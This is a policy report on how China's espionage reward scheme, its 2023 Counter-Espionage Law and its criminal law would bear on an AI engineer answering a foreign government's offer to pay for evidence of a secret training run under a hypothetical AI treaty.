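# State rewards for reporting foreign espionage recruitment in China and Russia

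## Foreign offers of money and the rewards set against them

A reporting reward is money or an honour that a state gives someone for reporting espionage, or a foreign attempt at recruitment, to its security service. China pays such rewards, and it punishes people who sell information abroad, in the worst cases with death. Russia relies more on treason charges, undercover operations and immunity for people who turn themselves in. Both systems would matter more if governments began to pay for evidence about secret AI projects, because many of the people with that evidence would live under these laws.

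Suppose a group of states has agreed to cap the size of AI training runs, and one government suspects a rival of cheating. It announces, in the rival's language, that it will pay several million dollars for proof of a forbidden run. An engineer at an AI company in the rival country reads the announcement at home. For some months, the engineer has watched a cluster of chips do work that the company has not officially declared.

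The government has made a foreign reward offer, a public promise to pay for information about a state's hidden activities. It has to decide how much to promise, what proof to demand and what protection to give. The engineer is an insider, someone whose job gives access to that information, and can answer the offer, ignore it or go to the authorities. A colleague at the next desk matters as much as the government and the engineer, because the colleague may notice odd questions or a copied file, and the colleague's own government will pay for a report. The colleague can earn that reward by naming the engineer, without any proof about the training run. Since everyone has read the offer, reporting the offer itself is unlikely to earn anything, so only the people who answer it are worth reporting.

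### Why an AI agreement might depend on insiders

No such agreement is in force. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, contains a full draft of one. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic on a chip) and monitor runs above 10^22. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24, so the ban would cover a repeat of work that companies have already done. They concede that the political will for such a deal does not yet exist.

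A deal of this kind needs verification, or checks on whether a state is keeping the agreement, and some of these checks rely on what insiders disclose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent methods. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. The methods that rely on people could start sooner, because the technical ones still have unsolved problems. Until engineers solve them, Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the technical methods.

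AI research also leaves little physical evidence. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but data centres and chips are the only inputs to AI research that leave a notable physical footprint, and research needs relatively few chips (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). Scher cites an estimate that developers worked out around half of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using less computing power than eight high-end chips provide. No known detection method could reliably find every cluster of that size.

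People are harder to hide than chips. Baker and colleagues counted 287 names on the published contributor list for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. Those lists leave out many others who could notice a violation, such as data centre construction and maintenance crews, suppliers and finance staff. A violator could scatter the chips over many small sites to escape notice, but *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that installing and running hundreds or thousands of sites takes a much larger team than one big cluster, so more people could notice the violation.

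Proposals for AI agreements often include paid informants. Scher puts whistleblowers at the top of a list of ways to find covert projects and suggests a programme modelled on that of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher would add guaranteed asylum for informants and their families. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also proposes asylum, along with reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. It rates whistleblower programmes as highly feasible and estimates that they would take less than a year to set up. *Article X* of the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about superintelligence, provides for confidential reporting channels with the option of anonymity.

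The SEC comparison makes the idea look better than it is, though. An American who reports a fraudulent employer to the SEC may fear retaliation from the employer but has the state on their side, whereas an engineer who answers a foreign reward offer has to fear their own state. A feasibility rating measures how easily someone could set up a programme, not whether anyone inside a closely watched laboratory would use it.

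Baker and colleagues list the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as unclear. A state could confine the forbidden work to a small group of vetted and watched people. Their best answer to surveillance needs the suspected state's help. That state would regularly send relevant employees to a building that the verifying side secures, and all visits would be the same length so that nobody could tell who had talked. If a foreign state offers rewards against its rival's will, there is no such building, and the engineer has to make contact alone. There may also be fewer potential witnesses. Scher thinks that AI systems will probably do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement enters into force. Some people would still have to run the organisations and maintain the data centres.

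### Offers that governments already make

Parts of the engineer's situation already exist, because the US State Department publicly offers money to people inside or close to a hostile state's secret dealings. Its Rewards for Justice programme pays for information about hostile activity abroad. *Rewards for Justice* (US Department of State, 2024), a notice on North Korea, offers up to $5 million for information that disrupts the finances of people who support the North Korean state, including through cyber activity that helps it spread weapons. VOA's *North Korea Ship-to-Ship Transfers* advertises the same sum to people who know about the fleet that carries North Korean goods in breach of United Nations sanctions.

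The nearest case in AI is the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, an American bill that would reward people who report illegal exports of advanced chips. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a summary of the House version, says that an informant whose original information leads to a collected fine of more than $1 million would receive 10 to 30 percent of it, and that foreigners qualify. An employee of a Chinese company that had bought smuggled chips could thus claim at least $100,000 from the US government. The bill covers only export violations, so the employee would receive nothing for reporting a secret training run on lawfully bought chips.

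The CIA instead appeals to insiders directly without naming a price. It posted instructions in Mandarin, Korean and Farsi on how to contact it securely (CIA, 2024). In 2025 it released videos in Mandarin. Latin Times' *CIA Targets Disillusioned Chinese Officials in New Spy Recruitment Videos* quotes a caption to one, in which the agency asks whether the viewer works in "science, advanced technology" or knows people who do. Another video in January 2026 included a link to a secure form but, as Samaa TV observed, no mention of payment. The agency says the approach works, and TIME's *CIA Videos Seek to Recruit CCP Spies* reports its claim of earlier success with a similar campaign aimed at Russians, but nobody outside the agency can check this.

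Chinese AI companies are now explicitly among the CIA's targets. In September 2026 the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that information held by Chinese companies in fields such as AI and semiconductors can count as intelligence for the CIA. The fullest account of his remarks is China Military's *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026), a hostile commentary from the state newspaper Global Times, but CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026), from Singapore, also reported them. The commentary includes Beijing's claim that the CIA's networks in China have suffered a "fatal blow", partly thanks to public support, though both Beijing and the CIA have an obvious reason to sound confident.

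### Recruitment and the services that fight it

Recruitment is a foreign intelligence service's effort to get an insider to supply information, openly or under a false identity. The CIA recruits openly in its videos. The Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets* describes how Chinese military intelligence uses false identities against the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. An officer poses as a recruiter for a consultancy, advertises for analysts on a site such as LinkedIn or Upwork, and ranks the applicants by their likely access to sensitive information. The successful candidate writes a trial report on a harmless subject, such as international trade. The unnamed client then asks for more privileged information, and the conversation moves to an encrypted app. The client pays from a few hundred to several thousand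 dollars a report, often from the account of someone the candidate has never met.

China says foreign services use the same method against it. *Foreign espionage agencies recruit individuals in China through paid photography, research tasks* (Global Times, 2026) reports a warning from the authorities that foreign services hire people online to photograph equipment at military and technology exhibitions. Both governments stress that unclassified material matters, because an analyst who gathers enough harmless pieces can work out sensitive information from them.

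The Chinese warning came from the Ministry of State Security (MSS), which handles both foreign intelligence and counter-espionage (finding and stopping other countries' spies). As part of its foreign intelligence work, the MSS also collects AI secrets. Deccan Chronicle's *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026) reports that the ministry set up a working group under its chief, Chen Yixin, to gather intelligence on the chip industry and help Chinese companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips. In Russia, the Federal Security Service (FSB) investigates treason and espionage.

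Much of what these services protect is a state secret, meaning information that a state has classified by law or that its authorities later certify as having been secret. Later certification is a risk for the engineer, who might copy an unmarked record of which chips ran on which days and learn only once an investigation begins that it was already secret.

The engineer also cannot be sure who is making the offer. When the CIA published its videos in 2025, the links below them included a warning about fake accounts that might impersonate the agency (Stars and Stripes, 2025). Some of these accounts could belong to swindlers, and others could be part of a sting, in which an officer poses as a foreign recruiter and uses the target's response as evidence. Scher suggests a similar sting to enforce an AI agreement, with investigators posing as recruiters for a forbidden project to catch researchers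 willing to join. An AI engineer could then receive fake offers both from supposed foreign recruiters and from supposed recruiters for a forbidden project.

### Paying, punishing and sparing

A state that wants nobody to answer a foreign reward offer has three tools, and each acts on a different decision.

A reward for reporting makes the colleague more likely to name the engineer, and it makes the engineer afraid to confide in anyone. The second effect may be larger, because good evidence of a big training run could easily require more than one person's access. Rewards may also produce accusations from people who merely want the money. Baker et al. see the same problem in rewards for whistleblowers and suggest paying only for allegations that someone can confirm independently. This condition is only a small burden on the colleague. But the engineer has already taken the risk by the time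 anyone starts to check the evidence, and then faces a long wait for money that may never come.

The threat of punishment for answering a foreign offer can deter an engineer before any contact takes place. How well this works depends on how likely the engineer thinks the state is to find out, so a severe penalty and a well-advertised reporting reward strengthen each other.

Immunity for people who confess can influence the engineer after a first contact with the foreign government. If the law offers only punishment, someone who has sent one message and then panicked has every reason to stay silent and perhaps to carry on. A promise of immunity gives that person a reason to confess, and the confession shows the security service how the foreign side operates. But the promise also makes a first message seem less dangerous to someone who knows they can confess later. It can also make the offer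 less useful to the foreign government, which can no longer tell whether an informant has confessed and is now writing under supervision. If immunity goes only to those who come forward before the authorities know, rewarding a colleague for reporting the engineer shortens the time in which the engineer can still use it.

The United States has also had a law on rewards for espionage tips since 1994, when Congress extended a ten-year-old scheme of rewards for information about terrorism. Section 3071 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2023) allows the Attorney General to reward anyone whose information leads to an arrest or conviction, in any country, for espionage against the United States or for an attempt or conspiracy to commit it. Information that prevents or frustrates an act of espionage also qualifies. The Attorney General decides who gets a reward and how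 much. Congress removed the law's $500,000 ceiling in 2002, whereas the top tier of China's published scale starts at 100,000 yuan, which Ma's *China offers rewards of over US$15,000 for national security tip-offs* converts to a little over US$15,000. The American law also lets the Attorney General conceal an informant's identity and admit the informant's immediate family to witness protection. Officials who supply information in the course of their duties cannot be paid for it, but a private company's employee who reports a colleague could be.

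Other governments ask for the same reports without promising a reward. The Government of Canada tells people who suspect an approach to contact their employer's security office. It also lists telephone numbers for the intelligence service and the police, but does not mention a reward.

How much this matters to the engineer depends on details that differ between China and Russia. These include what the state pays and for what sort of report, which acts it punishes, and whether an unclassified document or an unanswered message counts. The two countries also differ on who can still escape punishment after replying to an offer, and how quickly that person must act. The engineer would need to know all of this before deciding whether several million dollars is enough.

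## China's 2022 rules on paying for national security tips

China has had a national telephone line for reporting spies, 12339, since November 2015. The state security bureau of the north-eastern province of Jilin launched it on the first anniversary of China's Counter-Espionage Law. Global Voices' *A National Hotline Encourages Chinese to Report Suspected Spies* (2015) noted that it was odd for a provincial bureau to open a national line, but that the main news portals, all under party control, promoted it.

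Many people online doubted that ordinary citizens could recognise a spy. An anonymous internet analyst offered them a guide, which went viral. Its eight signs included repeated study abroad, a vaguely defined job, an interest in sensitive subjects, and a habit of praising foreign countries at academic conferences. Yang Hengjun, a commentator and former Chinese official who had moved to Australia, objected that these signs would fit many intellectuals but not real spies. He added that once someone is suspected of spying, the authorities do nothing to clear them.

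In April 2017, Beijing's state security bureau offered 10,000 to 500,000 yuan (up to about US$73,000) for leads on espionage. A cartoon accompanying the rules showed a boy in the red scarf of the Young Pioneers reporting a bearded foreigner in a bandit's mask, according to Made in China Journal's *Beijing Offers Rewards for Reporting Spies*. According to a promotional video, which The China Project's *Cash for spies!* presents with English subtitles, the two upper tiers were 50,000 to 100,000 yuan and 100,000 to 500,000 yuan, and the bureau would call informants repeatedly until they took their money.

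According to South China Morning Post's *Whistle-blowers wanted*, the bureau would tolerate unfounded reports unless the informant had lied deliberately or meant to harass someone. The risk of malicious reports was clear from the start, though. Global Voices' *China's Latest Step to Root Out Foreign Spies* (2017) quotes supporters of the Communist Youth League who, in comments on the video, named a law professor, an economist and a history teacher as American spies. These were only social media comments, but the same people could have called the hotline.

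A reporting website in Chinese and English opened in April 2018. Hong Kong Free Press (2018) found that the site promised rewards for discovering espionage equipment and for tips about people suspected of buying or selling state secrets, but named no sums. It also invited reports on attempts to "overthrow the socialist system" and on foreigners who met people suspected of endangering state security.

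### A national scale of rewards

At this stage, national law rewarded only a "significant contribution". The Ministry of State Security's *中华人民共和国反间谍法实施细则*, the 2017 implementing rules for the Counter-Espionage Law, included in this, for example, an important clue that uncovered a crime seriously endangering state security. The rules set no payment for a modest but useful tip, and local authorities set their own. The south-eastern city of Putian offered up to 50,000 yuan in 2020. Its first payment, of 10,000 yuan, went the next year to a university student who had reported "reactionary speech" online, according to Sixth Tone's *China Offers Rewards Over $15,000 for National Security Tipoffs* (2022).

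On 6 June 2022, the MSS issued a national scale of rewards in its Order No. 2, which contains the Measures on Rewards for Citizens Who Report Conduct Endangering National Security. The Measures have 24 articles and took effect the same day. CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises companies on export controls, included a complete Japanese translation in its briefing *中国の改正「反スパイ法」に関する補足（その 2）* (2023). A ministry representative said the Measures would standardise existing rewards and motivate the public, according to KTVZ's *China offers $15,000 cash — or a ‘spiritual reward’ — for national security tip-offs*. The Measures contain no clause repealing local scales such as Beijing's.

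"Conduct endangering national security" covers much more than espionage. The 2017 implementing rules list eight other kinds, including publishing distorted facts that endanger state security, using religion to endanger it, and stirring up disputes between ethnic groups. Ma describes the underlying laws as vague enough to leave room for interpretation. One user of the social network Weibo asked whether a faked COVID-19 test would count. An engineer who sends company records to a foreign government would be a much clearer case. This breadth affects how to read any statistics on the scheme, because the state has rewarded some people, like the student in Putian, who never reported a spy.

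### From the call to the payment

Under Article 4, a colleague who has seen the engineer copying records of which chips ran on which days can call the 12339 hotline, use the website, write a letter or visit a security office. The colleague can also report through another state body or their own employer. Staff answer the hotline around the clock, and the ministry also takes reports through its account on the messaging app WeChat, according to *发现危害国家安全的行为,立即打这个电话!* (王, 2025), a report by the state broadcaster CCTV on the hotline's tenth anniversary. Callers should give names, times, places, telephone numbers or web addresses where they can, and keep any evidence. Officers may then ask to meet them.

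The colleague does not have to give a name, although Article 5 encourages it. An anonymous informant who wants a reward must supply some detail by which officials can identify them later. Article 6 forbids officials to reveal an informant's identity without consent. If the report puts the informant or close relatives in danger, they can ask for protection, and the ministry must act without a request where it sees the need. According to 王, informants must keep the matter secret too. The engineer could still guess who made the report from the investigators' first questions, for example if only three people sat near enough to see the copied file.

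Under Article 8, the tip must meet three conditions to earn a reward:

- It must name a definite target, or contain a concrete lead or facts about conduct that endangers national security.
- The ministry must not have known about the matter already. If it did, the tip must be more specific, detailed and accurate than what the ministry had.
- Investigators must confirm the tip, and it must have helped to prevent, stop or punish the conduct.

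The colleague can easily meet the first condition by naming the engineer. The second is harder to judge because the colleague cannot know whether officers are already watching the engineer. Even if they are, someone who works beside the engineer every day may well have details that the officers lack. A person who only forwards a foreign government's public advertisement would not meet this condition. Under the third condition, the reward depends on the investigation. If the engineer only thought about the offer and deleted the file, investigators may have nothing to confirm.

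Article 9 bars security officers and others with a statutory responsibility for such matters from collecting rewards. The second group must be fairly narrow, since Chinese law obliges everyone to report espionage they discover and a broad reading would exclude everyone. It is less clear whether a company's own security manager, whose job may exist because the state requires it, can collect. The ministry also pays nothing if it cannot identify or contact the informant, and it pays only once for the same information.

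An informant also gets no reward if the offence the authorities finally establish differs from the one reported. Suppose the colleague tells the ministry that the engineer is selling chip designs to a foreign competitor, but investigators find that the engineer has sent electricity records to a foreign government. Officials could treat this as the same matter or a different one, and the Measures contain no guidance on how to decide. A cautious informant might therefore describe only what they saw, without guessing at the offence. The informant gets no additional reward if the investigation uncovers further offences or offenders.

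When several people separately report the same thing, Article 10 gives priority to the first, based on when the ministry registered each report. People who report jointly count as one informant. Two colleagues who both noticed the copied file would therefore have to share a reward if they reported it together, so each would have a reason to report it alone, before the other did.

Officials decide the reward by weighing what the investigation found, how much harm the conduct did and how much the tip helped. They can give cash or a certificate, which Chinese officials call a spiritual reward. Article 12 sets four bands for cash rewards.

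| Cash reward | Conduct reported | The tip's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 yuan | Endangers national security | Some |
| 10,000 to 30,000 yuan | Endangers national security | Important |
| 30,000 to 100,000 yuan | Seriously endangers national security | Major |
| Over 100,000 yuan | Seriously endangers national security | Exceptionally major |

The Measures set no maximum for the top reward band and no minimum for the lowest, whereas Beijing's 2017 scale began at 10,000 yuan. Informants cannot work out the sum in advance, because officials decide whether a contribution is "important" or "major". The Measures provide no appeal against that decision, but Article 20 makes officials liable if they withhold a reward without good reason from someone who qualifies.

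A colleague who gives a tip may wait a long time for the reward. Article 13 gives the security bureau 30 working days to start the reward procedure, but this period begins only after investigators have confirmed the tip and the authorities have dealt with the conduct under the law. There is no limit on how long that takes, though the colleague can wait in safety, with a job and a salary. Article 14 then requires the bureau to decide the amount, also without a deadline. The bureau must inform the colleague within 10 working days of its decision, and the colleague has six months to collect the money in person or through someone else. Special circumstances can extend this to a maximum of three years. After that, the ministry treats the reward as abandoned.

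### False reports, silent employers and foreign informants

Article 21 makes informants liable if they invent facts to frame someone, use deception to obtain a reward, or report maliciously to make trouble and obstruct the security service. It also covers informants who cause harm by leaking secrets they learned while reporting. In these cases, the ministry must stop the reward procedure, cancel any award it has approved and recover any money it has paid. The Measures set no fines or prison terms of their own but refer to other laws, including criminal law where the conduct is a crime.

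The list allows for honest mistakes, as the Beijing bureau had promised in 2017. If the engineer was copying the records for an internal audit, a colleague who sincerely suspected espionage would lose only the reward. The accusation might do the engineer considerable harm, but none of the 24 articles compensates people who are wrongly accused or requires the ministry to clear their names. Yang had complained about this when the hotline opened.

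The ministry evidently worries about misconduct by its own staff too. Guiyang Daily (2022), carrying a report by the state news agency Xinhua, counted six situations in which officials are liable, compared with four for informants and two for employers. Officials may not forge reports or help others forge them, and they may not pass what they learn at work to an outsider who then reports it for the money. They are also liable if they fail to check a tip properly and so reward someone who does not qualify.

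Under Article 22, a company breaks the rules if an employee brings it information about a threat to national security and it reports the information late, conceals it or fails to pass it on, with harmful results. It also breaks the rules if it retaliates against an employee who has gone to the ministry. An AI company might want to keep a leak quiet to protect its reputation or to keep investigating officers out of its offices. Article 22 takes away much of its freedom to do so, although the Measures again leave the penalty to other laws.

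Companies already had similar duties under rules the ministry issued in April 2021, which CISTEC also translates. These require every organisation to report suspected espionage promptly and train its staff against it. The ministry also lists priority organisations, based on their industry, level of secrecy, foreign contacts and past incidents. Those on the list must vet employees before they start secret work, have them sign security undertakings, brief staff before they travel abroad and interview them when they return. A leading AI developer would be an obvious candidate for the list, so the engineer and the colleague may both have had training on foreign recruitment and which number to call to report it.

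The colleague still risks losing priority by reporting through the company. Article 4 recognises this as a proper channel, but priority depends on when the ministry registers the report. If the company's security office spends a week on its own inquiries, someone else who noticed the copied file can call 12339 and have their report registered first.

Foreigners can also receive rewards. Article 23 applies the same rules to people from outside the mainland, a term that a Shanghai police regulation defines as foreigners and residents of Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. A visiting researcher or foreign engineer at a Chinese laboratory could therefore earn a reward for naming a Chinese co-worker, so the co-worker cannot assume that a foreign colleague is safer to confide in.

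### How many people report, and who collects

China Daily's *Cash rewards help combat espionage* (2018) reports that Beijing's bureau received nearly 5,000 tips from Chinese citizens and people living overseas in about a year under the 2017 rules. The main national figure comes from November 2026, when the ministry announced that the authorities had honoured and rewarded more than 800 people since 2019, according to Global Times' *More than 800 people honored for reporting activities endangering national security* (2026).

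The share of tips that earned a reward cannot be calculated from these figures, because the 5,000 tips came from a single city in one year, while the 800 people were counted across the whole country over almost eight years, starting after that year had ended. The 5,000 include every tip, whatever it was worth. The 800 may include people who received only a certificate, and they may leave out people who received small payments from local bureaus, because the ministry describes nationwide award programmes. Chinascope's *Beijing Public Security Bureau Claims 5,000 Spy Tip-Off Calls Received* reports that a hotline operator declined to tell a VOA reporter how many of Beijing's tips had proved true.

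If Beijing alone had kept receiving 5,000 tips a year, it would have collected nearly 40,000 between the start of 2019 and November 2026, and 800 rewards would be, very roughly, 2 percent of that. Including tips from the rest of the country would lower the share, while including any local payments missing from the 800 would raise it. Nobody outside the ministry can make a better estimate, because the state does not publish the total number of reports, how many were false, or how much it has paid out. The ministry maintains that the number of reports keeps rising. Putian's 10,000 yuan is one of the few individual payments on record.

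The ministry says more about who the informants are. Its examples in 2026 were border residents who confronted suspicious people, fishermen who pulled surveillance devices out of the sea, a ride-hailing driver whose passenger was secretly photographing a sensitive site, and a university student who reported the sale of state secrets. Most of them noticed something physical in a public place. A fisherman or a driver could not see an engineer copying a file at work, and only the student seems to have come across a similar case. The ministry did not reveal who was selling the secrets or how the student found out.

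Earlier examples from Beijing involve academic research more directly. China Daily describes a doctoral student named Li, who was approached at an academic workshop by a man calling himself Peter and claiming to be a researcher at an international institute. They discussed academic questions by email, and Peter sent papers and small gifts. He then offered to help Li apply for permanent residency in the United States in exchange for information about a classified programme. Li reported him. The bureau identified Peter as a member of a foreign intelligence agency and paid Li a reward. In another of the bureau's examples, a former classmate from abroad had tried to obtain confidential academic information.

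The scheme can therefore reach people with access to secret research, but Li was the target of the recruitment and reported the recruiter. The engineer could do the same after a private approach if they had not handed anything over. Someone who has already done so needs leniency more than a reward, and Chinese law covers leniency separately. If the engineer answers a public offer instead, the ministry needs a tip from someone like the colleague, and none of the published examples clearly involves an employee who reported a co-worker.

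The absence of such cases from the ministry's examples is weak evidence that they do not happen. The ministry chooses its examples to encourage the public, and tips from fishermen make better publicity than a betrayal inside a secret programme. Under Article 17, it can hold an award ceremony only if the informant agrees and it can keep the matter secure. A colleague who had reported the engineer would have good reason to refuse, since everyone else in the laboratory would learn from the ceremony who had made the report.

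## China's 2023 Counter-Espionage Law

China's Counter-Espionage Law defines espionage, and that definition partly determines which tips can earn a reward. The standing committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, passed the law in November 2014 and revised it on 26 April 2023. The revision, which took effect on 1 July 2023, broadened the definition and expanded the law from 40 articles to 71.

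Wu Yuliang, who presented the first draft in August 2022, told the committee that the old definition of espionage was unclear, that precautions against espionage were inadequate and that the security service lacked powers. Wang Hongxiang listed nearly the same problems when he reported on a later draft in April 2023, but he called the old definition too narrow rather than unclear. The committee mostly widened the definition rather than clarifying it.

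### What counts as espionage

The table compares Article 38 of the 2014 law with Article 4 of the revised law.

| Conduct | 2014 law | Added in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Endangering national security for a spy organisation, or in collusion with one | Covered | Nothing |
| Links with a spy organisation or its agents | Joining the organisation, or accepting a task | Going over to them |
| Obtaining or supplying information for other foreign bodies | State secrets and intelligence | Other documents, data, materials and articles bearing on national security and interests |
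| Turning state officials against China | Inciting, luring or bribing them | Coercing them |
| Network attacks linked to a spy organisation | Not listed | Attacks on state bodies, organisations that hold secrets and critical information systems |
| Pointing out targets to an enemy | Covered | Nothing |
| "Other espionage activities" | Covered | Nothing |
| Spying on a third country from China, or with the help of Chinese citizens | Not listed | Covered if it endangers China's security |

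The Chinese verb translated as "going over to" is *toukao*, which means to go to someone for shelter or support. English translations of it differ. The legislature's own English version, in China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), uses "surrendering to". LexisNexis' *Counter-Espionage Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2023)* (2023) uses "seeking refuge with", and the law firm Pillsbury (2023) uses "seeking to align with". The first two suggest someone who has changed sides, like a defector, but a person could seek to align with a foreign agency by sending one email from home.

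The law does not define what counts as "going over" to a spy organisation. Under the 2014 wording, officers had to show that a person had joined a spy organisation or accepted a task, unless another part of the definition applied. They can now also act against someone who has offered to help and is still waiting for a reply, if they regard the offer as going over.

People may also find it hard to know who counts as a spy. The 2017 implementing rules leave it to the MSS to certify spy organisations and their agents. They define an agent as anyone who, instructed or funded by a spy organisation or one of its members, endangers China's security or gets others to do so. The rules do not require the ministry to publish its decisions. The CIA is an obvious candidate, but a job applicant cannot look up whether the ministry has certified a consultancy that buys reports for an unnamed client.

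The clause on information covers any foreign institution, organisation or individual other than a spy organisation, so it would include a foreign ministry, a newspaper, a university or the inspectorate of an AI treaty. Under this clause, answering a reward offer from an international body is therefore no safer than answering one from a foreign government.

The clause covers a Chinese employee who colludes with the foreign body. Under the 2017 rules, collusion includes planning espionage together, accepting money or instructions for it, and making contact and getting help with it. The rules also treat foreign organisations' branches in China and residents without Chinese nationality as foreign. Giving a file to a foreign colleague in China can therefore count in the same way as sending it abroad.

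It is less clear what the file has to contain, and English versions of the law add to the confusion. The Chinese phrase is *guojia anquan he liyi*, "national security and interests". Pillsbury's summary of the clause omits "and interests", although the firm's introduction keeps it. China Daily's version has "national security or interests", and a US government bulletin quoted in Vumetric's *US authorities warn on China's new counter-espionage law* (2023) has "national security interests".

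If someone sold a foreign buyer a report on how much Chinese companies pay for electricity, the report could matter to the economy but hardly at all to defence. It would probably fall outside Pillsbury's summary and the American wording, but inside China Daily's. Chinese courts apply the Chinese text, which includes interests and does not limit them to defence. Its *he* ("and") leaves some doubt about whether a document has to bear on both security and interests.

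### The duty to report

Article 16 requires any citizen or organisation that discovers espionage to report it promptly to the security service. The 2014 law contained the same duty but promised rewards only for major contributions. Article 9 now also promises rewards to people who report espionage, and CISTEC notes that legislators added this at the last stage of their review. By then the MSS had been using its national scale of payments for ten months, so the change gave an existing practice a firmer legal basis.

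The law sets no specific penalty for a person who notices espionage and stays silent. But under Article 60, someone who knows about another person's espionage crime and refuses to give information or evidence when officers ask can receive a warning or up to 10 days' detention, along with a fine of up to 30,000 yuan. The 2014 law allowed up to 15 days' detention but no fine. If the refusal is itself a crime, the case goes to the criminal courts.

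The 2017 rules make it hard to plead ignorance because they apply either when evidence shows that a person knew about the espionage or when officers have explicitly told the person about a crime against national security. A colleague who only suspected something could therefore be punished for refusing to talk once officers had named the suspect.

Under Article 54, anyone who knowingly gives a spy information, money, technology or a place to work, or hides the spy, faces the same administrative penalties as the spy. A colleague who knowingly lends a spy a password therefore faces much greater legal risk than one who sees a copied file and doesn't report it. Before any investigation starts, the colleague who stays silent faces little risk of penalty under these articles, and the state relies on duty and the prospect of a reward to get a report.

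### Searches and exit bans

Article 25 allows officers to inspect the phones, computers and software of "relevant" people and organisations if the head of a security bureau at city level or above approves. The 2014 law covered a narrower range, electronic communication equipment, and did not specify who had to approve inspections.

Article 25 lets officers inspect a phone or other device without suspecting its owner of anything. They may look through someone's bag, which usually reveals far less than a phone, only if they suspect espionage or do not know who the person is. Article 28 also requires suspicion before they search a person or premises. If a device inspection uncovers a danger to national security, officers order the owner to remove it, and they may seize the device if the owner refuses or the danger remains. This procedure seems better suited to insecure equipment than to suspected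 spies, but officers inspecting a phone for security flaws may also see its messages.

Article 26 lets officers obtain documents and data with the same level of approval. They can summon a suspect for questioning for up to eight hours, or 24 hours in a complicated case that may lead to detention or prosecution.

Article 33 of the law also allows two kinds of exit ban. A provincial bureau can stop anyone suspected of espionage from leaving China, a power the security service already had under the 2017 rules. The ministry can stop a Chinese citizen from leaving if, once abroad, they might harm national security or cause major losses to national interests. The citizen need not have done anything wrong. This second ban must last for "a certain period", but the law sets no maximum.

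The ministry could impose an exit ban on someone because of what they know, before any foreign government contacts them. Several proposals for AI treaties include a promise of asylum, but that is of little use to an informant who cannot reach the border.

### Penalties without a trial

Article 54 sets general penalties for espionage too minor to be a crime, which the 2014 law did not. The security service can issue a warning or detain a person for up to 15 days, and it can add a fine of up to 50,000 yuan or impose the fine alone. If the person made at least 50,000 yuan from the espionage, the fine is between one and five times the gain. Companies can be fined up to 500,000 yuan, or between one and five times their gain if it exceeds that amount.

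Legislators softened these fines somewhat. Wang reported that local authorities, experts and members of the public had asked for the fines for minor violations to be adjusted, and that his committee had agreed, so that the penalty would fit the fault. Anyone penalized can request an official review within 60 days and then sue within 15 days of the result. Article 55 allows leniency for those who turn themselves in.

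Under Article 63, the state recovers a spy's illegal gains and anything those gains have since earned. Someone who received 100,000 yuan for documents could lose that sum and also be fined up to 500,000 yuan, even if the case never went to court.

Article 64 also lets the security service recover every benefit that the spy, close relatives or other connected people received because of the espionage, if the money came from a spy organisation or its agent. If a foreign government paid school fees for an informant's child, the service could still recover the money. But if the payer were, for example, an international inspectorate, the service would have to rely on Article 63 or certify the inspectorate as an agent of a spy organisation.

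### The crimes behind the law

The Criminal Law sets the long prison terms for espionage, and China Daily published an English text as *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020). Article 110 punishes anyone who endangers national security by joining a spy organisation, accepting a mission from it or its agent, or pointing out bombing targets to an enemy. The sentence is ten years to life, or three to ten years in relatively minor cases. Prosecutors do not have to show that the defendant handed over any information.

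Article 111 covers anyone who steals, spies out, buys or illegally provides state secrets or intelligence for a foreign organisation, institution or individual. The recipient can be a newspaper, for example, rather than a spy agency, and the offence applies whether or not the recipient paid. The ordinary sentence is five to ten years, but accepting a mission from a spy agency ordinarily carries at least ten.

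The Supreme People's Court defined "intelligence" in an interpretation that took effect in January 2001. The term covers anything that involves national security and interests and is not yet public, or that should not be public under the relevant rules. The information need not be classified. The CECC, a US commission that monitors human rights in China, provides the Chinese text and a partial translation in *Interpretations of Certain Issues Regarding the Specific Laws to be Used*.

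The court also linked sentences under Article 111 to the grade of the secrets. The three grades, from highest to lowest, are top secret, highly secret and secret.

| Sentence under Article 111 | What the person obtained or supplied |
|---|---|
| Up to five years, or a lighter penalty | Intelligence, or one or two items graded secret |
| Five to ten years | One or two highly secret items, three or more secret items, or anything that did other serious damage |
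| Ten years to life | Any top secret item, three or more highly secret items, or anything that did other especially serious damage |

Under Article 113, a court can impose the death penalty for either crime if the harm to the state and people is extremely serious or the circumstances are extremely grave. It can also confiscate the offender's property, a heavier loss than returning the proceeds. For crimes under Article 111, the Supreme People's Court reserves the death penalty for acts already in the highest of the three sentencing bands. An offense involving unclassified intelligence can fall in that band if it did enough damage.

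Under the court's interpretation, supplying an unmarked item to a foreigner counts as the crime of supplying state secrets if the person knew or should have known that the item bore on national security and interests. "Should have known" is a demanding standard for technical staff, whose ordinary working files may carry no marking.

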